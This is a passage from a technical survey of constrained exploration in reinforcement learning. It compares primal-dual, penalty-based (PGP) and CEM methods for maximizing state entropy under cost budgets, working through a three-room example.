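They also assume that the map from parameters to visitation frequencies is locally invertible, and write that the usual softmax policy, with one score per action, satisfies this assumption. Strictly, it does so only if we fix one score in each state, as Wolf and colleagues do.

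The guarantees are loose in practice. In the three rooms, one term in the violation bound, C₀²/2 divided by T^(1/3), stays above 0.01, a tenth of the budget, until about 2 billion updates. At the faster rate, it would reach that level after 1.6 million. A smaller budget d makes the bound looser, because C₀ grows roughly as 1/d when the known safe policy has zero cost. At d = 0.01, C₀ is 41.5, while the true multiplier is 3.9.

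Neither version of the paper tests the method on entropy. In the 2022 experiment, a particle moves toward a target while keeping its state visits close to those in a demonstration. The later experiments use a similar task on grids of 8 × 8 and 20 × 20 cells. On these grids, VR-PDPG learned faster than a version without averaging. A version that used 100 new runs per update instead of past estimates did only marginally better than VR-PDPG. The published curves for the larger grid average the best 12 of 60 parameter settings, so they show little about how much tuning the method needs.

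### The price in three rooms

To isolate the effect of the price, suppose the agent finds the exact best policy after every price change. At price ω, it spends a share e^(−ω)/(2 + e^(−ω)) of its time in C. The price starts at zero and has no cap, and the budget is 0.1. Each table entry gives the price, then the share of time in C.

| Round | Step size 5 | Step size 20 | Step size 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
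| 1 | 0; 33.3% | 0; 33.3% | 0; 33.3% |
| 2 | 1.17; 13.5% | 4.67; 0.5% | 5.83; 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.34; 11.6% | 2.76; 3.1% | 3.37; 1.7% |
| 4 | 1.42; 10.8% | 1.37; 11.2% | 1.29; 12.1% |
| 5 | 1.46; 10.4% | 1.62; 9.0% | 1.81; 7.6% |
| Eventually | 1.50; 10.0% | 1.50; 10.0% | alternates between 0.98; 15.7% and 2.42; 4.3% |

With a step size of 5, the price rises toward 1.504 but never reaches it, so every policy is slightly over budget. With a step size of 20, the price overshoots, so the policies are first far under budget, then alternate between over and under budget by shrinking amounts. With a step size of 25, the alternation never dies out.

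The limit on the step size η depends on how strongly the agent responds to the price ω. Near the solution, a small increase in ω lowers the time in C by d(1 − d) = 0.09 times that increase, so each update multiplies the error in ω by 1 − 0.09η. The updates converge only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be below 22.2. The factor is 0.55 for η = 5, −0.8 for η = 20 and −1.25 for η = 25.

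The step size limit is 12.5 for a budget of 0.2 and 202 for a budget of 0.01. At the smaller budget, a step size of 5 is safe but slow, taking about 14 updates to halve the error in the price.

PDPG does not find the exact best policy after each price change, so the policy lags behind the price. Suppose each update moves the share of time in C only a tenth of the way toward its best value for the current price, and the price responds to the old policy's cost. With a step size of 5, the price then swings above and below its target instead of approaching it from one side. By the time the agent gets within budget, the price has risen too far and takes time to come down. Near the solution, the agent is over budget for about 15 updates and under it for the next 15, and the swings shrink by a little over half per cycle. In this version, the updates settle only if the step size is below 11.1.

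When the budget is zero, no finite multiplier enforces the constraint, so the multiplier keeps rising, though only logarithmically. After t updates with exact policy steps and step size η, the share of time in C is about 1/(ηt). With a step size of 5, that is 0.02 percent after 1,000 updates. PDPG's theorems do not cover this case, because Slater's condition fails.

### How an average can hide violations

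Each update adds η times the excess cost to the price. As long as the price stays below its cap, adding up all the updates gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\bar c(\theta_t)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\omega_T-\omega_0}{\eta\,T}.$$

The average excess therefore goes to zero whenever the price stays bounded, however much the individual policies vary. In the run with a step size of 5, the price rises by about 1.5, so the excess costs sum to about 0.30. That averages 0.003 per round, although all 100 policies exceed the budget.

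In the run with a step size of 25, an agent that picks one of the two final policies at random for each episode spends exactly 10 percent of its time in C on average. Its combined visits have the highest entropy the budget allows, 0.949 nats. But one of the policies exceeds the budget by more than half, and the other has an entropy of only 0.840. Ying and colleagues point out that a policy picked at random from the run meets their bound in expectation. This is true of its expected cost but not of its expected violation, because policies that stay under the budget offset those that exceed it. In the example, the expected excess is zero, while the expected violation, which counts only overspending, is 0.029.

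For a neural network, averaging the weights does not help, because different weights can produce the same behavior. For example, a small network can compute x as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Its two hidden units have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units reverses the sign of all four weights but leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the output is also zero. As Wolf and colleagues say, averaging policy networks in parameter space is generally ill-defined.

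Averaging the occupancy measures works, as does storing all the policies and drawing one per episode, but both have the same drawbacks as Frank-Wolfe mixtures. A designer could also test the stored policies and keep the best one within budget, but the theorem does not guarantee that any one of them is both close to optimal and within budget.

With an ordinary reward, even exact policy steps do not help. Suppose the three-room agent earns 1 per step in C and nothing elsewhere, with the same budget of 0.1. Its best policy stays in C all the time when the price is below 1 and avoids C completely when the price is above 1. For any constant step size, the price eventually oscillates around 1, and about one policy in ten spends all its time in C. At a price of exactly 1, all policies are equally good, so the price alone does not determine a policy within the budget.

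State entropy is easier in this respect because each price has a unique best state distribution, which changes smoothly with the price. So if cost depends only on the state, the method converges when the price steps are small enough and the policy steps are exact. This guarantee doesn't cover approximate policy steps, and Ying and colleagues leave a guarantee for the final policy to future work.

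### Zero violation by aiming below the budget

PDPG-0, also from *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods*, runs the same updates with the budget reduced to d − δ. If δ is at least as large as the bound on the average violation, the average cost meets the original budget. The bound shrinks as T^(−1/3), so δ can shrink at the same rate, and the loss of entropy shrinks with it. The result holds only when T is large enough to make δ smaller than ξ, the amount by which the known safe policy stays under budget. The extended version gives a detailed proof for exact gradients and states that the result also holds with sampled data.

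The zero again refers to the average. Suppose the algorithm in the three-room example aims for a budget of 0.09 instead of 0.1, which lowers the best entropy by about 0.016 nats. With exact policy steps and a step size of 5, every policy from the fourth round on is within the original budget. With a step size of 25, the policies eventually alternate between spending 11.5 and 6.5 percent of the time in C, so the average cost is within the original budget but every second policy exceeds it.

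Other methods that work directly on the occupancy measure also achieve zero violation. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2022) estimate an explicit model of the environment from visit counts and need a stronger form of Slater's condition, according to Wolf and colleagues. Bai, Bedi, Agarwal, Koppel and Aggarwal (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, need only the usual form. They combine a conservative constraint with a primal-dual method that Wolf and colleagues describe as regularized by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This regularization penalizes the distance between two distributions, which can make updates steadier.

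Bai and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε⁴ for VR-PDPG. However, it stores one number for each state-action pair, so it is impractical for large state spaces and does not apply directly to neural-network policies. Zhang and co-authors (2024) study an offline variant, in which the agent learns from existing data. This suits settings where trial runs are dangerous, but a fixed dataset provides little information about states that were never visited. Their method also relies on a model of the environment.

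### Guarantees for the final policy

Most guarantees for the final policy concern constrained MDPs with ordinary rewards. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, point out that averages hide oscillation and overshoot. Their two methods update the policy and the price together at the same step size. One adds policy entropy to the objective, which makes the best policy unique, and a quadratic term that pulls the price toward zero. The other uses optimistic gradient steps, which reduce oscillation by predicting the next gradient from recent ones. With a suitably tightened budget, both methods can guarantee that the final policy stays within the original budget.

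The pull on the price damps oscillations but introduces an error. If we subtract 0.01ηω from the price at every update in the lagging three-room example, with a step size of 5, the swings shrink by about 73 percent per cycle instead of 56. But the price settles at 1.36, and the agent spends 11.4 percent of its time in C. A designer who needs more accuracy has to weaken the pull or tighten the budget to compensate.

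Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, combine a price with a quadratic penalty. With entropy in place of their ordinary reward, each round would maximize

$$H(\rho_\pi)-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Big[\max\Big(0,\;\bar c(\pi)-d+\frac{\omega}{\beta}\Big)\Big]^2,$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm then updates the price using the new policy's excess cost. Because the quadratic term already discourages violations while the policy is being optimized, the agent responds less abruptly to a change in price.

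In the three rooms with β = 20 and the textbook price step of β, the agent spends 15.1 percent of its time in C in the first round, then 11.6 and 10.5 percent. Near the solution, each round multiplies the error in the price by 1/(1 + 0.09β), which is 0.36 here. This factor lies between 0 and 1 for every positive β, so the error shrinks without changing sign. With an ordinary price update of the same size, the factor was −0.8. Lu and colleagues use half the textbook step, which is slower but does not oscillate here either. However, each round requires a nearly optimal policy for a harder objective, and a large β makes that problem ill-conditioned.

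For ordinary rewards, they prove that the final policy comes within ε of optimal and exceeds the constraint by at most ε after on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy-gradient evaluations. In continuous-control tasks, the method performed about as well as strong baselines. Their proof treats each round as a concave problem over occupancy measures, which would stay concave with entropy as the objective, so extending the method to entropy looks plausible. But their analysis of how to solve each round would have to be redone for a reward that changes with how often the policy visits each state.

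*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, improved the rates. If the algorithm solves for a nearly optimal policy before each price change, about 1/ε² gradient evaluations are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With K policy updates per price change and a good initial policy, the exponent of 1/ε is 2 + 3/2^K, so a single update gives 1/ε^3.5. Unlike most earlier results, these rates do not require that the agent can start in every state. The method regularizes with policy entropy, which has efficient solvers based on the Bellman equation. State entropy has no such equation, so the rates do not carry over directly.

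| Work | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Concave, including smoothed entropy | Average over the training run |
| Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal | Concave | Zero violation, with an explicit model |
| Bai and colleagues | Concave | Zero violation, working on occupancy measures |
| Zhang and co-authors | Concave | Offline learning with an explicit model |
| Ding and colleagues, last-iterate methods | Ordinary reward | Final policy |
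| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Ordinary reward | Final policy |
| Lu and colleagues, regularized price updates | Ordinary reward | Final policy |

None of these results guarantees that the final policy of a neural-network learner has high state entropy and stays within its budget. Wolf and colleagues prove a guarantee for the final policy of PGP, a method that replaces the changing price with a fixed quadratic penalty. Their guarantee applies to smoothed state-action entropy in finite environments.

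## Solving it with a penalty on violations

A primal-dual method has to adjust its price on cost throughout training. PGP, the Policy Gradient Penalty method of Wolf and colleagues, avoids this by subtracting the squared overspending, times a fixed weight β, from the entropy. It maximizes

$$H(\rho_\pi)-\beta\,\big[\bar c(\pi)-d\big]_+^2,$$

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A policy within budget pays nothing. One that is over budget by 0.04 pays four times as much as one that is over by 0.02. Wolf and colleagues use state-action entropy, but the examples here use state entropy, as before.

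### One iteration

PGP runs the current policy B times and estimates from these runs how often the agent visits each state and what it spends. The estimates determine one pseudo-reward for entropy and one for the penalty. For a cost that depends only on the state, they add up to

$$r(s)=-\log\hat\rho(s)-1-2\beta\,\big[\hat c-d\big]_+\,c(s),$$

where ĉ is the estimated cost per step and the 2 comes from differentiating the square. PGP then takes one policy-gradient step with this reward, using the same B runs, and collects new runs for the next iteration.

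This is the pseudo-reward of the primal-dual method with the multiplier ω replaced by 2β times the current excess. In the three-room example, with a budget of 0.1 and β = 100, an agent that spends a third of its time in each room is over budget by 0.233, so 2β times the excess is 46.7. The pseudo-reward is then −46.6 in C and 0.10 in A and B, which drives the agent out of C. If it overshoots and spends only 4 percent of its time there, the excess is zero and C has the highest pseudo-reward, 2.2 compared with −0.27 in A and B. The pseudo-rewards are equal when the agent spends 10.7 percent of its time in C.

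### Why reusing the batch biases the gradient

The gradient of the penalty is the product of 2β, the excess, and the gradient of the expected cost. PGP estimates the excess and the gradient of the expected cost from the same runs. When those runs visit C unusually often, both estimates are too large, so their product is too large on average.

For example, suppose each run is a single choice, and the agent picks C with probability 0.2. Suppose also that half of all batches show C in 10 percent of runs and the other half in 30 percent. The estimated excess over a budget of 0.1 is 0 or 0.2, which averages to the correct 0.1. With a softmax policy, the estimated gradient of the cost is 0.08 or 0.24, which averages to the correct 0.16. The product should be 0.016, but it is 0 in half the batches and 0.048 in the rest, for an average of 0.024, which is 50 percent too high.

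A second batch for the excess would remove this error but would double the number of runs. Wolf and colleagues keep the single batch and bound the bias. For any fixed reward, the policy-gradient estimate is biased only because runs stop after T steps. They therefore compare PGP's estimate with the one that the same runs would give under the exact pseudo-reward. The difference is at most a constant G times the error in the pseudo-reward. Because G holds for every possible batch, the argument does not need the two estimates to be independent. The error in the pseudo-reward is in turn at most L times the error in the estimated visits, which averages at most 1/√B. Together these give

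$$\|\text{bias}\|\;\le\; D_T\,\gamma^T+\frac{G\,L}{\sqrt B}.$$

The first term accounts for the missing steps, and D_T grows only linearly with T. For a softmax policy with one score per action, G is at most 2/(1 − γ), or 200 for γ = 0.99. L measures how fast the pseudo-reward changes with the visits. It is proportional to β, so a heavier penalty requires larger batches.

When the agent is clearly over budget, as in the example, the bias falls as 1/B, which is faster than the bound. Near the budget, it falls as 1/√B, which matches the bound. If the true excess is zero, batches that overestimate the cost add a penalty, but batches that underestimate it cannot add a negative penalty to offset it.

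### How much violation remains

At the maximum of the penalized objective, a little more time in C adds as much entropy as it adds penalty. If x is the share of time in C, this means

$$\ln\frac{1-x}{2x}=2\beta\,(x-0.1).$$

The left side is the multiplier for a budget of x. PGP therefore finds the best policy for a slightly larger budget, at which the multiplier equals 2β times the excess. When the excess is small, that multiplier is close to the original ω, so

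$$\text{excess}\approx\frac{\omega}{2\beta}.$$

The estimate is never too low, because the multiplier does not rise as the budget grows.

| Penalty weight β | Time in C (percent) | Excess | Estimated excess, ω/(2β) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 | 0.0515 | 0.0752 | 1.013 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 0.0071 | 0.0075 | 0.959 |
| 1,000 | 10.07 | 0.00075 | 0.00075 | 0.950 |

By the same rule, lowering the target by the right amount removes the violation. With β = 100 and a target of 0.0925 instead of 0.1, the agent spends exactly 10 percent of its time in C. The designer doesn't know ω beforehand but can estimate it after a run as 2β times the measured excess. The augmented Lagrangian method lowers the target by the measured excess after each run and then trains again.

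A squared penalty always leaves some violation when the budget binds, because its slope is zero at the budget. An unsquared penalty, β[c̄ − d]₊, has slope β as soon as the agent overspends, so in the example any β above 1.504 leaves no violation. But its gradient jumps at the budget, and the convergence proof for PGP requires a gradient that changes smoothly. Wolf and colleagues prefer the unsquared penalty when the constraints themselves are not smooth. With exact gradients, a related algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations for the unsquared penalty, compared with 1/ε⁶ for the squared one.

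PGP also gives a usable answer when the budget is zero, a case in which exact entropy has no finite multiplier. With that budget in the three rooms, the agent spends 1.7 percent of its time in C when β = 100 and 0.26 percent when β = 1,000.

### The guarantee for the final policy

Because β stays fixed, PGP improves the same objective from the first update to the last. In a primal-dual method, every price change alters the objective, so progress in one round may not count in the next. The proof for PGP follows the gap g between the current penalized objective and the best entropy within the budget. As in the proof for PDPG, it considers moving a fraction κ of the way along the straight path to the optimal occupancy measure. After N updates with step size η,

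$$\mathbb E[g_N]\;\le\;(1-\kappa)^N g_0+\frac{a\,\kappa}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,e^2}{2\kappa},$$

where a is a constant and e² is the squared bias plus the variance of the gradient estimate. The first term shrinks with every update. The designer makes the others small by choosing the batch size, and κ is only a device of the proof.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The objective and the constraint must be smooth. For entropy, Wolf and colleagues add σ = ε/(4|𝒮||𝒜|) inside the logarithm, where ε is the target error. The three rooms have nine state-action pairs, so at ε = 0.1 a pair that no run has visited gets an entropy pseudo-reward of 5.9 instead of infinity.
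- The map from policy parameters to visitation frequencies must be locally invertible, as hidden convexity requires.
- Strong duality must hold with a finite multiplier. The bound on the penalized objective does not need this, but the step from there to a bound on the violation does.

That last step is short. If a policy overspends by s, duality limits its extra entropy to ωs, while the penalty costs it βs². If its penalized objective is within δ of the best entropy allowed by the budget, then βs² − ωs ≤ δ, and so

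$$s\;\le\;\frac{\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2+4\beta\delta}}{2\beta}.$$

Wolf and colleagues choose a weight β of order 1/ε and an accuracy δ of 1/β. The final policy's expected entropy is then within ε of the best, and its expected violation is at most ε, after order 1/ε² updates with batches of order 1/ε⁴ runs. The total number of runs is of order 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the length of each run grows only with log(1/ε).

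The expected violation includes only costs above the budget, but it is an average over training runs, so a single run can still end with a violation above ε.

### What the guarantee requires at ε = 0.1

Ignoring all constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes a penalty weight of 10 and 100 updates with 10,000 runs each, or a million runs in total. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes a trillion runs.

The constants are large too. For the three rooms, the formula for the weight,

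$$\beta=\frac{(\omega+1)\big(\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2+2}\big)}{\varepsilon},$$

gives 89 at ε = 0.1. The number of runs grows as β⁶, which is about 500 billion. Smoothing the entropy adds a factor of up to (|𝒮||𝒜| + 1)³, or 1,000 here. In practice PGP needs far less data; Wolf and colleagues used as few as eight runs per update in their grid world, and they call the required batch size conservative.

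An error of 0.1 may also be too large. When the budget is 0.1, a violation of 0.1 doubles the permitted time in C. In this example, the inequality for s gives a tighter bound of 0.022 on the violation, so the expected time in C is at most 12.2 percent. In general, a designer has to choose ε well below the budget, which requires many samples because the number needed grows with the sixth power of 1/ε. The weaker guarantee for VR-PDPG's training average needs only on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples.

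The theorem covers only finite MDPs, so it applies to the four-room flat but not to a robot with continuous joint angles. Even in a finite environment, neural networks usually violate the invertibility assumption, because many small changes to the weights leave the behavior unchanged.

### Constraints other than a cost

PGP accepts any smooth convex function of the occupancy measure as a constraint, and each constraint can have its own squared term. For example, a linear constraint can set a minimum task reward, so that the agent explores as widely as it can while still earning at least that reward.

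Another is a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, such as an expert's. The penalty part of the pseudo-reward is then −2β times the excess divergence times

$$1+\log\hat\lambda(s,a)-\log\hat\lambda_{\text{ref}}(s,a),$$

which discourages the agent from visiting a state-action pair much more often than the reference policy does.

Suppose an agent following the reference policy in the three rooms spends 0.8 of its time in A and 0.1 in each of B and C. With a limit on the divergence between state distributions, the best distribution is proportional to these shares raised to the power ω/(1 + ω). At a limit of 0.119 nats, ω is 1 and the power is one half, so the shares become 0.586 for A and 0.207 for each of B and C. The agent still spends most of its time in A, but the entropy of its state distribution rises from 0.639 to 0.965 nats.

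If the reference policy never enters a room, any visit to that room makes the divergence infinite, so the agent cannot explore there and the smoothness assumption fails. Wolf and colleagues also test a limit on the Euclidean distance between the two occupancy measures, and this limit still allows such visits.

### Penalty or multiplier

PGP has fewer settings to tune than a primal-dual method, which needs an initial multiplier, a step size for updating it and usually a cap on it. The weight PGP gives a constraint also cannot lag behind the policy, which removes one cause of oscillation. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary constrained MDPs that found methods without a multiplier simpler and sometimes faster for these reasons. Multiplier methods can also have guarantees for the final policy, as Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues prove for ordinary rewards.

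The main drawback of keeping the residual violation small is slower training. Suppose the three-room agent could adjust its share of time in C directly by gradient steps. The objective's curvature just above the budget is about 11 + 2β, so a safe step size is about 1/(11 + 2β). Starting from 2 percent, the agent reaches its budget after 1 step with β = 10, 8 steps with β = 100 and about 80 with β = 1,000. The penalty is zero until the agent reaches the budget, but the steps have to be short because the penalty rises steeply above it. Larger weights also slowed training in the grid world of Wolf and colleagues.

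A large penalty weight β also amplifies noise. If the estimated cost has a standard error of 0.01, PGP's effective multiplier on the cost typically moves by 2 with β = 100 and by 20 with β = 1,000, although the correct value is about 1.5. A learned multiplier with a step size of 5 moves by only 0.05 per update and averages out the errors over many updates. Because PGP's effective multiplier cannot fall below zero, the noise makes the agent more cautious on average. If β = 1,000, the errors are normally distributed with this standard error, and the steps are short enough to average them out, the agent would settle at about 9 percent of its time in C, below the budget instead of slightly above it.

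The right penalty weight β depends on the units of the cost. Wolf and colleagues suggest setting β in inverse proportion to the scale of the cost. But the penalty squares the cost, so if a step in C costs 50 instead of 1 and the budget is rescaled to match, β has to be 2,500 times smaller to produce the same policy.

### The case against penalties in deep learning

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give three reasons for designers to treat non-negotiable requirements as constraints instead of adding them to the training objective with fixed weights.

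One problem is that there may be no fixed weight that gives the right solution. Their example minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. The weighted sum cos x + c sin x is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. A small c gives sin x = 1, which is above the limit, and a large c gives sin x = 0. No value of c puts sin x at the limit, where the correct solution lies.

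They also argue that weights are hard to tune because a weight sets a trade-off rather than a specific level. They needed seven full training runs to find a suitable weight for training a network with at most half of its connections active. In a small classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of 20 weights hit that target, but a Lagrangian method hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes for its multiplier.

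Their third reason is accountability. If a language model must never give unsafe answers but its designer only penalizes them, training may produce a model that gives a few unsafe answers in exchange for being slightly more helpful. Lowering the penalty's weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

Wolf and colleagues respond that a squared penalty can have strong guarantees even in noisy, non-convex reinforcement learning if the algorithm uses the structure of the problem. They cite an earlier version of the position paper, whose title opposed penalties in general. The two groups disagree less than the titles suggest, because the later version opposes only fixed weighted sums and states that classical penalties on violations "fall outside our critique".

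The cosine example shows why squaring the violation matters. With a limit of 0.5 on sin x and a squared penalty of weight 10, the minimum is at sin x = 0.531, and a larger weight brings sin x closer to 0.5. Gradient descent can still get stuck at the endpoint π/2 if it starts nearby, because this problem has no hidden convexity. The assumptions of PGP's theorem rule out such traps.

A squared penalty is also easier to tune. In the three rooms, the agent spends 15.5 percent of its time in C under a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, and 6.3 percent under a fixed penalty of 2. Only a fixed penalty near 1.504 gives 10 percent. With a squared penalty, any weight above 100 keeps the share between 10 and 10.7 percent, so an overly large weight slows training but hardly changes the result. The budget also remains in the objective as an explicit number that others can check.

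The argument about accountability still partly holds, because a squared penalty permits a small violation by design. A designer with a strict limit would need to lower the target or add a multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting with a plain Lagrangian method and moving to damped updates or the augmented Lagrangian if it oscillates, though they acknowledge that damping adds its own settings. Their experiments use small supervised tasks in which the constraint is easy to measure, so they provide little evidence about exploration, where the agent must estimate its entropy and cost from its own runs.

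## The CEM algorithm for continuous control

Yang and Spaan designed Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM) for robots with continuous states, which PGP's guarantee does not cover. CEM adds a learned penalty on cost to MEPOL and trains a single neural-network policy.

CEM works with episodes of T steps and undiscounted costs, so d is again a budget per episode. Yang and Spaan are mainly interested in agents that start from a few states. If episodes could begin anywhere, the agent might cover the environment best by staying where it starts.

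### One epoch of training

CEM trains in epochs, each with four steps:

1. Run the current policy for 20 episodes and record the states, actions and costs.
2. Average the total costs of these episodes and use the result to update the multiplier ω.
3. Take gradient steps on the policy, up to 30 of them, until its visits have moved too far from those in the recorded episodes.
4. Discard the recordings.

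The multiplier update in step 2 is

$$\omega \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\omega+\eta_\omega(\hat C-d)\big),$$

where Ĉ is the average episode cost and η_ω is a step size. Step 3 then reduces the loss

$$J(\theta)=-\hat H_k(\theta\mid\theta')+\frac{\omega}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a_i\mid s_i)}\,A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here θ′ are the parameters of the old policy, which produced the N samples, and Ĥ_k is the importance-weighted nearest-neighbor estimate of entropy. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the expected discounted future cost of taking action a in state s, minus the old policy's average discounted future cost from s. CEM trains a second neural network to estimate future costs.

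Suppose the 20 episodes cost 60 on average, the budget is 25 and η_ω is 0.01. The multiplier then rises by 0.35, say from 1.00 to 1.35. If an action has a cost advantage of 2, making it 10 percent more likely raises that sample's cost term by 0.2 and its contribution to the sum in the loss by 0.27, so the change is worthwhile only if it adds enough entropy to offset this increase.

The published algorithm adds the gradient of this loss to the parameters, which would lower entropy and raise cost. Since the loss is meant to be minimized, the update should subtract the gradient.

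### What CEM takes from MEPOL

CEM takes its finite-horizon objective, entropy estimator and repeated policy steps on one batch from MEPOL. It adds the multiplier and the cost advantage, and without them it is the same as MEPOL.

CEM differentiates the entropy estimate with respect to the policy parameters, as Mutti and colleagues do, without explicitly computing a pseudo-reward. The first step after collecting a batch still amounts to a policy gradient with the usual pseudo-reward, −ln ρ(s) − 1, where ρ is the nearest-neighbor density estimate and each sample shares its reward with its neighbors. Later steps in the same epoch reweight the samples to account for the change in policy.

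CEM also keeps MEPOL's trust region, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the state distributions of the old and new policies to δ. As published, both algorithms check this limit before each step, so they stop at the first policy that exceeds it, though the excess is small if the steps are small.

The limit also matters for the cost term, which accounts for the new probability of each action but not for the different states that the new policy will reach. This error is small if the state visits hardly change. However, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the share of time spent in any region changes by at most 22 percentage points for a divergence of 0.1, and by at most 71 points for δ = 1. If the budget allows unsafe states 5 percent of the time, even the tighter limit could allow a large violation after a single epoch.

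### Real costs for the multiplier, discounted costs for the policy

Yang and Spaan update the multiplier using undiscounted costs because the budget limits these, and a batch of episodes gives a direct estimate of them. For the policy gradient, they use discounted costs because the undiscounted cost of the rest of a long episode is a noisy measure of a single action's effect. It includes costs from many later events that the action did not influence.

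To connect the two measures, they define a discounted budget:

$$\bar d=\frac{d}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this gives 25/(1,000 × 0.01) = 2.5. That is the budget of 0.025 units of cost per step multiplied by 100, the sum of the discount weights over an endless run.

The conversion assumes that the expected cost is the same at every step. The table shows what happens when it varies. All three policies incur a real cost of 25 per episode, but at different times. We can measure their discounted cost from the start of the episode, or average the discounted future cost from every visited state.

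| When the agent incurs the cost | Discounted cost from the start | Average over visited states |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| Evenly over 1,000 steps | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |

The last policy's cost is close to zero when measured from the start, although its real cost uses the whole budget. Its discounted cost, averaged over visited states, is almost exactly 2.5.

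Yang and Spaan justify the mixture of costs with a theorem on replacing one cost measure with another. Let g be the real cost minus d, and ḡ the discounted cost minus d̄. At an optimum that uses the whole budget, the gradient of entropy equals ω times the gradient of g. If ḡ = h(g) for some increasing function h, the gradient of ḡ is h′(0) times the gradient of g, so the same policy is still a solution, with the multiplier ω/h′(0). In the example, h′(0) is 1/(T(1 − γ)), or one tenth, so the multiplier becomes ten times as large.

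The theorem assumes that h is strictly increasing, but its proof also requires h′(0) to be positive. For example, h(x) = x³ is strictly increasing but has slope zero at zero. The proposed conversion is linear, so it avoids this problem.

A function h can exist only if policies with equal real costs also have equal discounted costs. When discounted costs are measured from the start of the run, they range from 0.001 to 22.2 across the three policies, so no such function exists. Yang and Spaan first define the discounted cost as a sum from the start of the run, but in their convergence argument they average it over visited states, as the argument requires.

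Even the average undercounts early costs, because each cost contributes only to the future costs of the states visited up to that step. A cost at step 10 therefore contributes to far fewer of them than a cost at step 900, and a cost reaches 90 percent of its full weight only after about 230 steps. The approximation requires episodes much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, here 100, and little cost near the beginning. Yang and Spaan assume such long episodes, but the horizons in their experiments range from 300 to 1,200 steps.

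The algorithm does not use the discounted budget d̄, which cancels because the policy loss contains only the difference in discounted cost between the new policy and the old one. Only the real costs determine whether ω rises or falls, so if training settles, the measured average cost is at or below d, even when the approximation is poor.

The approximation affects which policy the agent learns. The cost term counts every visited state equally and discounts each cost by its delay from the action, not from the start of the episode. A hazard in the last 25 steps therefore gets full weight for the actions just before it, but a cost 200 steps after the action that caused it gets only 13 percent.

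The entropy term has no such discount. Suppose a move sends the robot toward a rarely visited region, where it will reach a hazard 200 steps later. The move gets full credit for the new coverage, but only 13 percent of the damage counts against it. A higher multiplier can make up the difference, but it then gives too much weight to immediate costs. The robot may stay within its budget and still cover less than it could, because it avoids the wrong risks.

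### The convergence argument

Yang and Spaan describe CEM as approximately convergent. They base this on a theorem from *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021). Qin, Chen and Fan study agents that maximize an ordinary reward under limits on how often they visit each state. In one example, electric vehicles drive through Manhattan, and the limits prevent too many of them from gathering at any charging station.

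The algorithm of Qin and colleagues keeps a separate multiplier for each state. A standard reinforcement learning method improves the policy for the current multipliers, and the algorithm then raises the multiplier of every state the agent visits too often. The proof allows imperfect policies, as long as each one's Lagrangian is within ε of the best possible value. Multiplier updates that are large compared with √ε improve the dual function, so the updates must eventually become small. A general result on dual methods then implies that the multipliers are close to optimal.

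CEM has a single multiplier for total cost. If its policy steps also come within ε of the best Lagrangian value, Yang and Spaan conclude that it reaches a multiplier ω̂ with

$$|\hat\omega-\omega^*|\le\psi\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu},\qquad |D(\hat\omega)-D(\omega^*)|\le \xi\,\varepsilon/\mu^2,$$

where ω* is the optimal multiplier, D is the dual function and μ measures how strongly the objective curves. The constants ψ and ξ have no stated values, so the result does not give a numerical error.

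The theorem requires the negative of the objective to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola. Yang and Spaan acknowledge that negative entropy may not be strongly convex, and they suggest adding a regularization term if it isn't. In the doctoral dissertation *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which has a chapter on CEM, Yang (2023) asserts that negative entropy is strongly convex.

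Which of them is right depends on the state space. The second derivative of x ln x is 1/x. With finitely many states, no share x exceeds 1, so the curvature is at least 1. In continuous spaces, x is a density and can be much larger. A robot that spends all its time in one centimeter of a corridor has a density of 100 per meter, where the curvature is only 0.01, so strong convexity requires an upper limit on the density. Entropy still fits the theorem better than the ordinary reward of Qin and colleagues, which is linear in the visits and has no curvature unless they add some.

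Yang and Spaan also assume that costs depend only on the state. This assumption suits a hazard on the floor, but not the electric vehicle they use to motivate undiscounted budgets. The vehicle's battery use depends on how hard it accelerates, so two actions in the same state can have different costs.

The assumption about policy steps is harder to satisfy. CEM takes at most 30 gradient steps per epoch on a neural network, using estimates of entropy and cost, and the trust region may stop it earlier. Nothing in the argument shows that these steps bring the policy within a small ε of the best one for the current multiplier. The state-visit distributions that stationary policies can achieve over a finite horizon also may not form a convex set, so the policy can get stuck at a local optimum. If ε is large, the bounds still hold but are too loose to be of much use.

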